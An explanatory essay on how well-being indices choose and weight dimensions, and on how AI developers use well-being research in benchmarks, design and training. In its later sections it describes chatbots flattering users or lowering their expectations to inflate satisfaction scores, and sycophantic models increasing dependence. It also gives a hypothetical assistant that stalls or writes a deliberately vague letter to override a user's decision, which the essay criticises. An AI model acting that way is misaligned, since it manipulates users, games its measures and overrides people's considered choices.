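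Francisco Rodríguez, who defended the index, held that money values for longevity and schooling are irrelevant to the HDI and that calculating them is incorrect. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this puzzling, because Rodríguez also agreed that the old index was deficient for assuming constant trade-offs. A defender could fairly say that income in the HDI stands for people's capabilities, so the formula doesn't put a price on life. But a country can still lose income, gain years of life and keep the same score, so someone has to defend the rate at which the index trades one for the other.

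Ravallion proposed using an index from a different family, which Satya Chakravarty devised. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* reports that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings of countries. Anyone who finds a ranking sensible must already have a view about which countries are doing better. Economists can use such views to correct a formula, and would be foolish to ignore them, but doing so adds their own value judgments to the index.

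UNDP openly makes the value judgment that income above $75,000 per person should add nothing to a country's HDI. In 2023, nine countries, including Norway, Qatar and Singapore, were above that limit. Because the limit is published, someone who thinks Norwegians would benefit from more money can challenge it.

### Whose values set the weights?

In May 2025, the UN Secretary-General appointed a group of economists and statisticians to recommend measures that complement gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces. The report of this High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, *Counting What Counts* (2026), reviews the main ways to choose weights. Each of them depends on somebody's values, though the values don't always enter at the step where people look for them.

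Equal weighting lets whoever draws up the list of indicators decide how much each part of life counts, though it seems to favour no one. The group grants that equal weights are transparent and easy to explain, but calls them "essentially arbitrary". Its own list has 14 indicators of current well-being in eight domains, with three indicators for material conditions and work and one for social cohesion. If a statistician weighted the indicators equally, material conditions and work would count for 21 per cent of the total and social cohesion for 7 per cent. If she weighted the domains equally instead, both would count for 12.5 per cent.

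Statisticians can instead derive weights from patterns in the data, for instance with factor analysis. Suppose income and health rise and fall together across a country's regions, while social ties vary independently. An analyst who looked for the single dimension that best summarised the data would give social ties little weight, but their independence from income and health is no reason to think they matter less to anyone's life. The expert group warns that such methods leave value judgments implicit. The analyst makes such a judgment when she treats dimensions that vary together as more important.

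Experts can choose weights by deliberation, and they can at least give reasons for their choices. The group said it chose its eight domains because they have strong empirical backing, other well-being frameworks consistently include them, and policy can influence them. The last reason suits a tool for governments, but it would exclude something like religious faith, however much it mattered to people. Relying on other frameworks also carries over whatever earlier committees valued.

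Practical considerations also affected the group's choice of indicators. It preferred figures that many countries already produce, and it took nearly half of its indicators from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. In its consultations, many participants warned against indicators that were politically sensitive or whose methods were in dispute. Loneliness is the only indicator of social cohesion among the measures of current well-being, though the group says that cohesion is more than the absence of loneliness. These compromises are sensible, but an index built on these indicators would give no weight to things nobody has yet learned to measure.

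Governments can also ask the public. Between 2010 and 2012, the UK's Office for National Statistics consulted people on a national measure of well-being, beginning with a debate called "What matters to you?" The results reflected the values of the people who took part, as well as those of the officials who wrote the questions, sorted the answers under headings and found a statistic for each. People who didn't take part had no say. The expert group says that consultation in general can make the choice more legitimate, but that the results depend on how organisers frame the questions and whose voices they hear.

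The consultation also produced a list of things that matter to people, but no weights for them. A woman who says her health and her friends matter to her has not said how much of one she would give up for the other. By 2026, the UK was tracking 59 indicators (UN, 2026).

The OECD's Better Life Index lets visitors to its website choose the weights. They rate the importance of eleven topics, such as housing, health and life satisfaction, and the site compares countries using those ratings. A visitor who cared only about income and health would rank Region A first, while one who cared mostly about friends would rank Region B first. Of the methods described here, this is the closest in spirit to Haybron and Tiberius's pragmatic subjectivism.

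The OECD's values still affect the index through its choice of topics, the statistics under each topic and the scales. The scales matter because visitors are weighing scores, and they may not know what the scores stand for. Suppose each topic is scored from 0 for the worst country to 1 for the best. If the cleanest country's air is only slightly cleaner than the dirtiest's, but the richest country's average income is five times the poorest's, a visitor who rates clean air and income as equally important treats a slight improvement in air as equal to a fivefold rise in income, which she probably did not intend. A finance minister also cannot use thousands of personal rankings without choosing among them or averaging them.

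Surveys about trade-offs avoid the problem with scales by asking people to compare definite changes. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, asked several thousand Americans to choose between pairs of options that differed in various aspects of well-being. Weights can be estimated from these choices. If respondents split evenly between gaining two points of health and gaining three points of social ties, a typical respondent values one point of health about as much as one and a half points of social ties. Benjamin and colleagues estimated high weights for aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedom, as well as for happiness and life satisfaction. An index of satisfaction and mood alone would therefore omit much of what these people said they wanted.

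Here the respondents' values determine the weights, but the researchers use their own values to decide which aspects people can choose between. The researchers also assume that people's preferences are a good guide to their well-being. A desire theorist would mostly agree, though she might worry that people answer surveys carelessly. A hedonist would count the choices only as evidence of what people expect to enjoy. The young man raised in a monastery would give the outside world a low weight because he has never seen it.

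Averaging people's weights can also produce a weight that nobody supports. Suppose half the country thinks social ties should carry 20 per cent of the weight in the comparison between A and B, and the other half thinks 60 per cent. The average is 40 per cent, which is above the 37.5 per cent that B needs to come first, yet half the population would put A first by their own weights. This may be a fair compromise, but it needs to be defended as one.

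Some researchers instead estimate weights from life satisfaction, by calculating how strongly income, health and social ties each predict it. The expert group classes this as a way to learn people's preferences. The method spares respondents difficult hypothetical questions, but it assumes that people would choose whatever raises their satisfaction, and the painter might well choose a worthwhile project over a satisfied old age.

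Surveyed trade-offs are probably the best of these methods for a government that insists on one number, because respondents say how much of one dimension they would give up for another, which is what the weights are supposed to represent. However, the expert group reports that empirically based estimates exist for life expectancy but not yet for many other dimensions.

### Counting inequality

An index needs weights within each dimension as well as between dimensions. An ordinary average gives a dollar the same weight in a rich household as in a poor one. UNDP publishes a version of the HDI that gives more weight to the poor household's dollar. If two people have incomes of $10,000 and $40,000, their ordinary average is $25,000 and their geometric mean is $20,000. The geometric mean is 20 per cent lower, so UNDP would reduce the income score of a country with this distribution by 20 per cent.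 Making this adjustment for life expectancy, schooling and income lowers Nepal's score from 0.622 to 0.437.

The size of the reduction depends on a number that stands for how much a society dislikes inequality. UNDP sets this number at 1, and a higher one would reduce Nepal's score further. UNDP adjusts each dimension separately, so the adjusted score doesn't reflect whether the Nepalis with the least schooling also have the shortest lives.

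The expert group considered two possible headline figures. One raises household income per person in countries that are more equal than a fixed reference level and lowers it in countries that are less equal. The other also reduces the figure when health, environmental quality or another dimension falls below a benchmark, such as the median country's result. Both would be in units of money, which makes them easy to compare with GDP. But in the version of the second figure the group describes, a country already above the health benchmark would not raise its figure by becoming healthier. Someone who thinks every additional healthy year is good for people has a reason to object.

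### A dashboard with no weights

A government can also publish its indicators side by side without combining them. The expert group recommends a dashboard of 31 indicators and says its members could not agree on a headline index.

The dashboard would show a minister that A is ahead of B on income, behind on social ties and level on health. She could see where each region needs help, which a single score would hide. Sometimes she could rank the regions without weights. If A's score for social ties rose to 0.65, A would do at least as well as B on every dimension, and no choice of positive weights could put B first.

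In the original case, the minister does need to decide if she can afford either a business park in B or community centres in A, but not both. The dashboard has no weights, so she has to weigh the indicators herself, and she may do it without telling anyone or even noticing. She could also announce only the indicators that improved during her term. One argument for leaving the weighting to her is that voters can remove a minister but not a statistician. But they can hold her to account for the trade-off only if she says what it was.

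Officials who choose a dashboard still make value judgments. An indicator they leave out has a weight of zero for anyone who relies on the dashboard, and three indicators for work will probably attract more attention than one for loneliness. Participants in the expert group's consultations also warned that too much complexity could leave GDP as the default. A minister with 31 figures that point in different directions may go back to GDP, which everybody knows.

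Officials could lessen these problems by publishing a dashboard together with the rankings that follow from a range of reasonable weights. They would report that A leads B as long as social ties carry less than 37.5 per cent of the weight, and the minister could explain whether she gives them more or less than that. This is the same idea as checking a finding against rival conceptions of well-being. It shows which disagreements about weights would lead people to rank A and B differently, though it doesn't settle the ranking.

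### Should governments measure psychological needs?

Most national programmes that ask people about their own well-being cover life satisfaction and feelings. Many also include a "eudaimonic" measure, but countries differ over what it should cover. Martela and Ryan (2023), in *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being*, argue that governments should measure basic psychological needs for this part. They distinguish these needs from the sense that one's life is meaningful or worthwhile, which the UK and the European Union ask about. They would class that sense, like life satisfaction, as an overall judgment of one's life.

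If a survey doesn't have room for more, they recommend including one question each on autonomy, competence and relatedness. Finland's monthly Citizen Pulse survey already covers all three, as did a module of the European Social Survey. They say the list should stay open as evidence accumulates on other candidates, and that governments should continue to measure satisfaction and feelings.

Martela and Ryan's best argument is that measuring needs can help explain changes in well-being. If only satisfaction is measured and it falls, a government learns only that something is wrong, but if it also knows that relatedness has fallen, it has some idea where to look. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many employees had to work from home. This might have given them more control over their work, but Martela and Ryan cite research in which a loss of relatedness seemed to reduce their engagement and add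 to burnout. An employer who knew only that burnout had risen might have cut workloads, even though employees mainly missed their colleagues.

The proposal faces the same questions as the other methods. Psychologists choose the dimensions using criteria that already depend on a view of what it is to be well, and the public has no direct part in the choice. In a shorter article, *In selecting measures for a comprehensive assessment of well-being*, Martela and Ryan (2021) point to a study of 60 countries in which people widely agreed that values associated with the three needs were very important. This might reassure someone who wants policy to follow people's own standards, but it doesn't show that people would choose these three needs over others, such as safety, or what they would give up for them.

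Martela and Ryan propose no weights, which is wise because needs fit awkwardly into an index that also includes satisfaction and mood. Suppose an office averaged six scores: satisfaction, good feeling, the absence of bad feeling, autonomy, competence and relatedness. The last three are needs, so needs would make up half the index. If close relationships matter partly because they make people happier, a programme that helped people make friends would also count twice, for the friendships and for the happiness. Someone who thinks friendship is good in itself would welcome this, but a hedonist would call it double counting.

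The wording of the questions also affects what a government would find. In 2021, Martela and Ryan suggested measuring autonomy by asking whether people feel that their decisions reflect what they really want. In 2023, they suggested asking whether people are able to do the things they really want and value. A cleaner who can't afford to visit her parents abroad might say yes to the first question and no to the second. A country's autonomy score would probably depend more on income with the later wording.

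Measures of need can still be used for diagnosis. A minister can investigate why satisfaction has fallen without deciding whether relatedness is good in itself. But she needs evidence that relatedness is the cause, which correlations in a single national survey can't provide. So the case for adding three questions about needs to a survey is good, and much stronger than the case for adding three terms to an index of well-being.

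### The official position in 2026

Official statisticians have moved towards shorter lists without agreeing on a single number. The OECD's updated guidelines (OECD 2025) cut the core questions on subjective well-being to three and shortened the longer question sets on each component. They also added experimental questions for agencies that want to cover neglected topics. *Measuring eudaimonic components of subjective well-being*, an OECD working paper that fed into the update, had suggested measuring 12 elements of eudaimonia, with four as the core. The core survey kept only one eudaimonia question, on whether the things one does are worthwhile, which Martela and Ryan would not count as a measure of need. The OECD reports that countries now largely agree on how to measure life satisfaction but still differ over feelings and eudaimonia.

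The UN's 31 indicators go well beyond subjective well-being to include peace, human rights, inequality and the natural resources a country will leave to later generations. Some do not measure what is good for the country's current residents. Greenhouse gas emissions, for example, mostly harm people in other countries or in the future. The expert group's measures of current well-being include one question on life satisfaction and one on loneliness, so relatedness is the only one of the three basic needs that the dashboard comes close to covering.

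The expert group published its recommendations in May 2026 and asked governments to set up national dashboards by 2027, adapted to their own priorities. By July, Mexico had matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics. Member states remain as divided as the experts over a headline figure. According to a paper the UN circulated to them in September, after more than 160 submissions, some want no headline figure, some want a few, and others want one composite index. Talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia to negotiate a General Assembly resolution. Bizikova and Adhikari found the same division among commentators. Some think only a single figure can compete with GDP, while others think a single figure would defeat the purpose of replacing it.

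The expert group wants international lenders to consider the new measures when they decide which countries receive cheap loans, a decision that now rests mainly on GDP. The UN's September paper also raises the possibility that such measures could inform development finance over time. If lenders used a single index, a country's eligibility could depend on whether statisticians used an ordinary average or a geometric mean to combine its dimensions.

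## What can AI builders legitimately take from well-being research?

AI builders now use well-being research to evaluate their systems, guide design, and state their goals. Like a government that publishes a well-being index, a company that builds a chatbot has to choose which dimensions of well-being to measure and how to weight them. But the government can do little to raise its score except wait for its policies to work, while the company can train its chatbot to score higher. The chatbot also talks every day to the people whose well-being is at stake.

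### Well-being as a test score

AI developers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests, to compare their systems. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. They used it to test 28 large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

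The first five dimensions come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. He chose things that nearly everyone wants for their own sake. He also suggested measuring financial stability, since it helps people keep the other five. He thought that belonging to a religious community was a path to flourishing, like work or family, but did not count religion as a component of it. Faith was added as a seventh dimension by Gloo, the company that directed the research, which describes itself as a technology platform for "the faith ecosystem".

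Hilliard and colleagues give two reasons for adding faith. First, the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, found that people with an active church life tend to do better in other parts of life. Second, religious people often regard communion with God as central to flourishing. The Barna research suggests that faith helps to cause flourishing, which VanderWeele already accepted. The second reason supports counting faith as a component of flourishing, but only for religious people, and the benchmark applies it to everyone.

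About 70 per cent of the questions have correct answers, and most of these come from existing tests. A model gains marks for health by identifying the hormone that links obesity to endometrial cancer, and for faith by naming the most important prayer in Judaism. The remaining questions ask for advice, such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?" Another language model, playing an expert in the dimension, grades the advice by answering 25 weighted yes-or-no questions. Advice gains 5 points if it agrees with at least three quarters of the dimension's principles, and loses 100 if it would promote harmful behaviour. It gains 1 point for disclosing its assumptions and uncertainties, and 1 point for strongly encouraging or persuading the user to act in line with the dimension.

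Suppose the painter asks whether to take the teaching post. A response that pressed her to accept for the sake of the salary and the company could earn the persuasion point from both the finance grader and the relationships grader. No item gives a point for leaving the decision to her. Hilliard and colleagues publish the weights, so anyone can notice this and object. The paper includes a reason for the large penalties, but not for making persuading someone worth as much as admitting doubt.

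Each dimension has three scores: the percentage of factual questions the model got right, the average grade for its advice on that dimension, and the average grade for advice on other topics that the grader considers relevant. The dimension's score is the geometric mean of the three, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores. OpenAI's o3 came first with 72. Its three scores for faith were 74, 43 and 25, which give it a faith score of 43. Without faith, its overall score would have been 78.

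Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call their pass mark of 90 "somewhat arbitrary", say that the mix of questions mainly reflects what was available, and warn of bias towards English-speaking cultures. They also say it would take a long-term study to find out whether people flourish after following the advice. A score of 72 is therefore one model's judgment of how well another model's answers fit one view of a good life, and no users took part in the test.

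### Grading the same models by another standard

Gloo's researchers later checked their results under a rival conception of well-being, as Alexandrova recommends. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026), Skytland, Parsons and colleagues graded 20 models on a revised set of 807 questions, first by a general standard and then by an openly Christian one. Every model scored lower by the Christian standard, and the average fell from 78 to 61. The fall was largest for faith (79 to 48) and smallest for health (80 to 75).

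One question came from someone struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical response recommended forgiveness as a way for the person asking to heal. It did well by the general standard but badly by the Christian one, under which forgiveness is an obligation and a response should make some reference to God or Scripture.

This is a good way to report a value-laden score. A reader can see that the choice between the two standards makes little difference to the results for health and a large difference to the results for faith. Skytland and colleagues also conclude that the models have a secular outlook of their own, which favours personal autonomy and the language of therapy. The forgiveness example supports this, but the fall in scores is weaker evidence, because a grader who looks for Scripture will mark down anyone who leaves it out, including a tactful priest who doesn't know whether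 the person believes in God.

The scores also depend on details that have nothing to do with religion. By the general standard, o3 scored 72 with the original questions and 84 with the revised set. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026) covers a further round in June, with 36 models. Gloo used the same grading models as before, yet the faith grader now marked 39 per cent of one model's responses on other topics as relevant to faith, up from 24 per cent. Gloo couldn't explain the increase, and noted that the companies behind the grading models may change them without its knowledge.

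*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark with more safeguards, which combines 809 measures of chatbot behaviour from 26 benchmarks. A language model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the chatbot, and another model judges whether the chatbot did something beneficial or avoided something harmful. Across 48,540 conversations, ten chatbots did the beneficial thing in 68.7 per cent of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful thing in 53.1 per cent.

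Human experts agreed with the judge in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed. The reported kappa of 0.667 means that agreement was two thirds of the way from chance to perfect, assuming guessing alone would produce agreement half the time. This agreement shows that the judge applies the criteria much as experts would, but not that the criteria capture what is good for people. For example, the benchmark counts doing a student's task without teaching him anything as harmful, but a student who already knows the material and has a deadline might disagree. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues themselves ask how anyone establishes the normative validity of such a construct. They leave the question open, but they publish the criteria and invite outsiders to propose others.

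### Designing for needs

Designers can also use well-being research before they have a finished product to evaluate. In *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* (2018), Dorian Peters, Rafael Calvo and Richard Ryan built a design model called METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience) on the three needs of self-determination theory (SDT). Positive Computing, a website for designers, offers five questionnaires based on the model. They measure how far a technology satisfies or frustrates people's needs when they adopt it, use its interface and do tasks with it, as well as in the behaviour it supports and in their lives overall.

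The separate questionnaires are useful because a product can satisfy a need in one place and frustrate it in another. The painter might find an AI assistant easy to control and feel more competent because it helps her finish grant applications. But if her sister used to come round to help with the forms, she may end up with less company, which a designer wouldn't learn by asking only about the interface.

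The evidence for METUX is fairly thin. Jeno, Diseth and Grytnes (2021), in *Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education*, surveyed 426 people and found that those whose needs were satisfied by the interface and tasks of a digital learning tool were more engaged, learned more and had higher well-being. The study surveyed people only once, so students who were already doing well may simply have liked their software more. *Wellbeing supportive design* (2021) turns SDT into 14 rules of thumb for designers and 28 strategies for applying them. It seems best to treat these as suggestions to test. They are openly based on SDT, so a designer who rejects its view of well-being can see where she disagrees.

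Researchers have begun to have language models fill in METUX's questionnaires in place of people. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) had four chatbots advise seven fictional carers, played by a language model, who had just learned that a relative had dementia. Another language model then rated the conversations, using METUX's questionnaire on life overall to rate the carers' needs. All four chatbots talked more than the carers did and began solving problems before they had explored the situation. This finding is informative because it concerns what the chatbots did, but the need ratings are harder to interpret. SDT defines needs as experiences, and no human took part in these conversations, so the ratings are guesses about how a real carer would have felt.

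### What companies say they aim for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish statements about their users' well-being. OpenAI writes that "less time in the product is a sign it worked", and ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of researchers and other experts to advise the company and help define healthy interactions with AI. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes parental controls and a planned feature that will let adults name a trusted contact. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported in December 2025 on how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also reported on its efforts to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear.

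Most of these measures need no theory of well-being, since hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists all have reason to want fewer suicides. Defining "healthy interactions" does require a view of what is good for people. Someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours each evening may be lonely and avoiding her friends, or she may be learning Portuguese. Whoever defines healthy use has to say what distinguishes these cases, and OpenAI has asked experts to help with this. On Alexandrova's view, the chatbot's users should have a say too. Another reason to involve outsiders is that a company that earns money from use has an incentive to define healthy use generously. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude is central to the company's commercial success. Outsiders can check whether a definition is too generous only if the company publishes it.

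### Do chatbots change how people are doing?

Trials with human participants can measure how chatbots affect the people who use them, which benchmarks can't. The best-known is a randomised trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), which focuses on loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. These outcomes differ in how much they assume about what is good for people. Most theories of well-being agree that loneliness is usually bad for people. Spending less time with others is bad for many people, but perhaps not for a contented hermit. Everyone depends emotionally on somebody, so researchers who count dependence on a chatbot as harmful have to say how it differs from dependence on a friend. "Problematic use" is a thick concept, meaning that it both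 describes behaviour and judges it to be bad.

The study looks at the behaviour of both the user and the chatbot, because each affects the other. Its introduction argues that heavy use alone can't explain how people fare. Consistent with this, *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of active users of companion chatbots, found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness. Longer sessions went with more problematic use, which in turn went with loneliness. People who used the chatbots more also had smaller social networks. They may have neglected their friends for the chatbot, or turned to the chatbot because they had few friends, and a survey can't distinguish these explanations. A trial can compare different chatbots fairly by assigning them at random, but if participants decide for themselves how long to talk, the same uncertainty about cause applies to any difference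 between heavy and light users.

Trials of other chatbots have had mixed results. Fonseca and colleagues describe a trial of a chatbot that experts had adapted for mental health care, which reported significant reductions in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with people on a waiting list. This is encouraging, but people on a waiting list get nothing, so some of the benefit may have come from receiving any attention. General-purpose assistants look less helpful. *Position*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper by Ashton Anderson, Harsh Kumar and colleagues, reports that Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily took personal advice from assistants but that their well-being did not improve. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic models made people more dependent on the system and less inclined to help others.

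Some people do feel close to chatbots. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), users described language models as meeting all three of SDT's needs, including relatedness, although the models also limited choices that the users' autonomy depended on. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) cites research in which students who learned with AI gained in autonomy and competence, but much less in relatedness.

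A chatbot user may feel connected without having a friend, like the widower whose card partners come for the whisky. Suppose a relatedness questionnaire asks whether the people she cares about also care about her. If she answers with her chatbot in mind, a high score doesn't show that she has the kind of relationship Fletcher or Rice would list as a good. Feeling connected can also do harm. The report on the MIT and OpenAI trial describes earlier research on Replika, a companion chatbot, in which emotionally dependent users often believed the chatbot had needs they must attend to.

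### Training a chatbot to raise a validated score

Developers train chatbots largely by asking raters which of two responses they like better, then making responses like the preferred one more common. Ashton Anderson and colleagues object that this rewards whatever pleases people immediately, even though someone who asks about a marriage or a career may need to hear something unwelcome. They want companies to offer an optional mode that aims at long-term well-being, including less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. Anderson and colleagues call such outcomes "useful optimization targets" because psychologists have validated questionnaires for several of them.

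Validation doesn't make a questionnaire a safe target, though, because psychologists validate scales on people whom nobody is pushing towards high scores. Suppose a person's life-satisfaction score depends both on how well her life is going by her own standards and on her halo bias. In an ordinary population, nobody is trying to increase the bias, so people with higher scores usually are more satisfied.

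Suppose a chatbot can respond to a discontented user in two ways. If it helps her confront a problem at work, her life improves, which adds 2 points to her well-being score, but she becomes more self-critical, which takes away 1, so the score rises by 1. If it praises her, nothing in her life changes, but she sees everything in a better light and her score rises by 3. Training the chatbot to raise this score will therefore favour praise.

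The usual statistical checks might not reveal this. Praise would raise her answers to all five statements of the Satisfaction With Life Scale together, so the scale would still look consistent. The chatbot could also raise her score by persuading her to expect less, and the gain might last for years. Plant's worry about governments talking citizens into higher ratings applies here too, but a chatbot could do it in private, every day, with arguments fitted to each person.

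Something similar has already happened with a cruder measure. OpenAI withdrew an update in 2025 because it had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and then changed how it used people's feedback. Questionnaires completed months later should be harder to inflate than instant approval, since the pleasure of flattery may fade. But they create what Ashton Anderson and colleagues describe as a credit-assignment problem. One score after three months may follow hundreds of conversations, and the developer can't tell which ones helped. Developers are then tempted to train on a quicker signal that seems to predict the later score, and the chatbot learns to produce that signal.

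Developers could reduce the risk by judging a chatbot partly on measures that played no role in its training. For instance, they could ask users' friends and relatives if they see any change, or check whether users did what they said they wanted to do. If satisfaction scores rise while friends see no change and the users' problems remain, something is probably wrong with the scores. Developers would also need to repeat this comparison after each round of training, because the earlier evidence for the questionnaire comes from people who had never talked to the new chatbot.

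### Which inferences are sound?

Signs that a product frustrates people's needs are a good reason to look more closely at it. People who feel controlled, incompetent or shut out usually feel bad, want things to be different, and lack something that appears on most lists of goods, so a builder can take these signs seriously without choosing between theories of well-being. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults associated dependence on chatbots with losing their own abilities. Their impressions don't prove that chatbots weaken anyone's skills, but they justify a trial of how well regular users write or calculate without help.

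Findings about needs are also useful as hypotheses. Research on relatedness might lead a company to suspect that an assistant should sometimes suggest calling a friend. The company could add the suggestion for a random half of the users who agree to take part, and see whether they spend more time with friends and are glad of it. If people found the suggestion patronising and ignored it, the company could drop the feature without rejecting SDT.

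Other conclusions need premises that the research doesn't supply. The formula's predictions of 4.2 for the painter and 3.8 for someone moderately satisfied on all three needs are scores on a questionnaire. A company that used such scores to rank its users' lives would be assuming that the questionnaire measures how well a life is going, which is disputed.

The research also doesn't show how much each need should count. Suppose an assistant is helping a man choose between a demanding job that will stretch him and an easier one near his brother. It could tell him what other people have found in similar situations. But if it recommended the demanding job because competence predicts satisfaction slightly better than relatedness does on average, it would be applying the average person's weights to a man who may care far more about his brother than most people do about theirs.

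The most serious mistake would be to override someone's considered choice in order to raise a need score. Suppose the painter asks her assistant to write a letter declining the teaching post. The assistant may have good evidence that the job would give her more company, and it could reasonably mention this once. It would be wrong to delay, or to write a letter so vague that the school asks again. Even if company would be good for her, that doesn't entitle anyone to arrange it against her wishes. Protections for people who talk about suicide are justified differently, by the danger of irreversible harm and by doubt that a person in a crisis is making a considered choice.

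### Is it neutral to give people what they ask for?

The usual objection to avoiding theories of well-being altogether and letting the assistant do whatever its users say they want is that this isn't neutral either. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, are among those who think that people's preferences are an inadequate standard for AI. Ashton Anderson and colleagues note that a company that has decided to learn from preferences must still decide which preferences to count, whose to count, over what period to measure them, and what limits to set. For example, a smoker might ask on Sunday for help quitting and on Monday for help ordering cigarettes. An assistant that follows the latest request favors Monday's preference over Sunday's.

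The reply is correct, and it shows that a company needs a justification whether or not it defers to its users. It doesn't show that a need score would be a better guide. A company might reasonably defer because it thinks people usually know their own good best, which is a claim about well-being that evidence could undermine. Or it might defer because adults have the right to run their own lives, even badly. This is a moral judgment, and it would still hold if people turned out to choose poorly often. It also gives the company a reason to respect the smoker's Sunday plan, if that is the one he endorses when he thinks about it.

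The optional mode that Ashton Anderson and colleagues propose fits this second justification well, because challenging people who have asked for it hardly overrides them. They want users to choose whether the assistant should simply carry out requests, think problems through with them, or challenge them, and to be able to overrule it in any case.

### A team that wants to support autonomy

Suppose a team building an assistant decides that it should "support autonomy". A man tells the assistant that his partner has been distant and asks it to write a message confronting her. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a similar example from an Anthropic study of disempowerment, the researchers' term for AI impairing people's ability to form accurate beliefs, make their own value judgments, or act on their own values. If the assistant confirms the man's suspicions without asking any questions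 and he sends its message word for word, he may do something he would never have done by himself.

The first of Alexandrova's three rules is to state the value judgment. When the team's members try this, they find that they mean different things by "autonomy."

| What the assistant does | Acting willingly (SDT) | Managing without help | Acting on his own informed values | Getting what he asks for |
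|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the message at once | Yes, if he endorses it | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Refuses until he has written a draft | Probably not | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Asks what happened and what he hopes for, then helps him write | Probably | Partly | Yes | Mostly |

They agree on a sentence: "We assume it is good for people to act on decisions that they would stand by after thinking them over, even if someone helps them to carry the decisions out." This rules out self-reliance as the goal, and some evidence supports that choice. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) reviews assistive technology and reports that products and policies that pushed people towards self-reliance, whatever they preferred, often frustrated their need for relatedness.

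The next rule is to check whether a finding holds under rival conceptions of well-being. The team runs a trial in which the assistant asks a random half of the participants questions before helping them with personal messages. Three months later, the team asks everyone about their mood, their satisfaction with life, whether their decisions felt like their own, and whether they regret anything they sent. It also asks some of their partners and friends how things are going. If the assistant's questions lead to fewer regrets and no other measure gets worse, hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists can all approve of the feature. But the results might conflict, for example if people feel that their decisions are more their own but are also more anxious because they think harder about what they send.

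In that case, the remaining rule is that the team should consult the people affected. They should include some who would find the questions irritating, such as a woman with dyslexia who knows exactly what she wants to say and needs help only with spelling. Teenagers and their parents may want something different. The team has an advantage over the transport minister because software, unlike a railway line, can vary from person to person, so each user could decide how much the assistant asks. The team would still have to choose the default setting, and anyone who never opens the menu will keep it.
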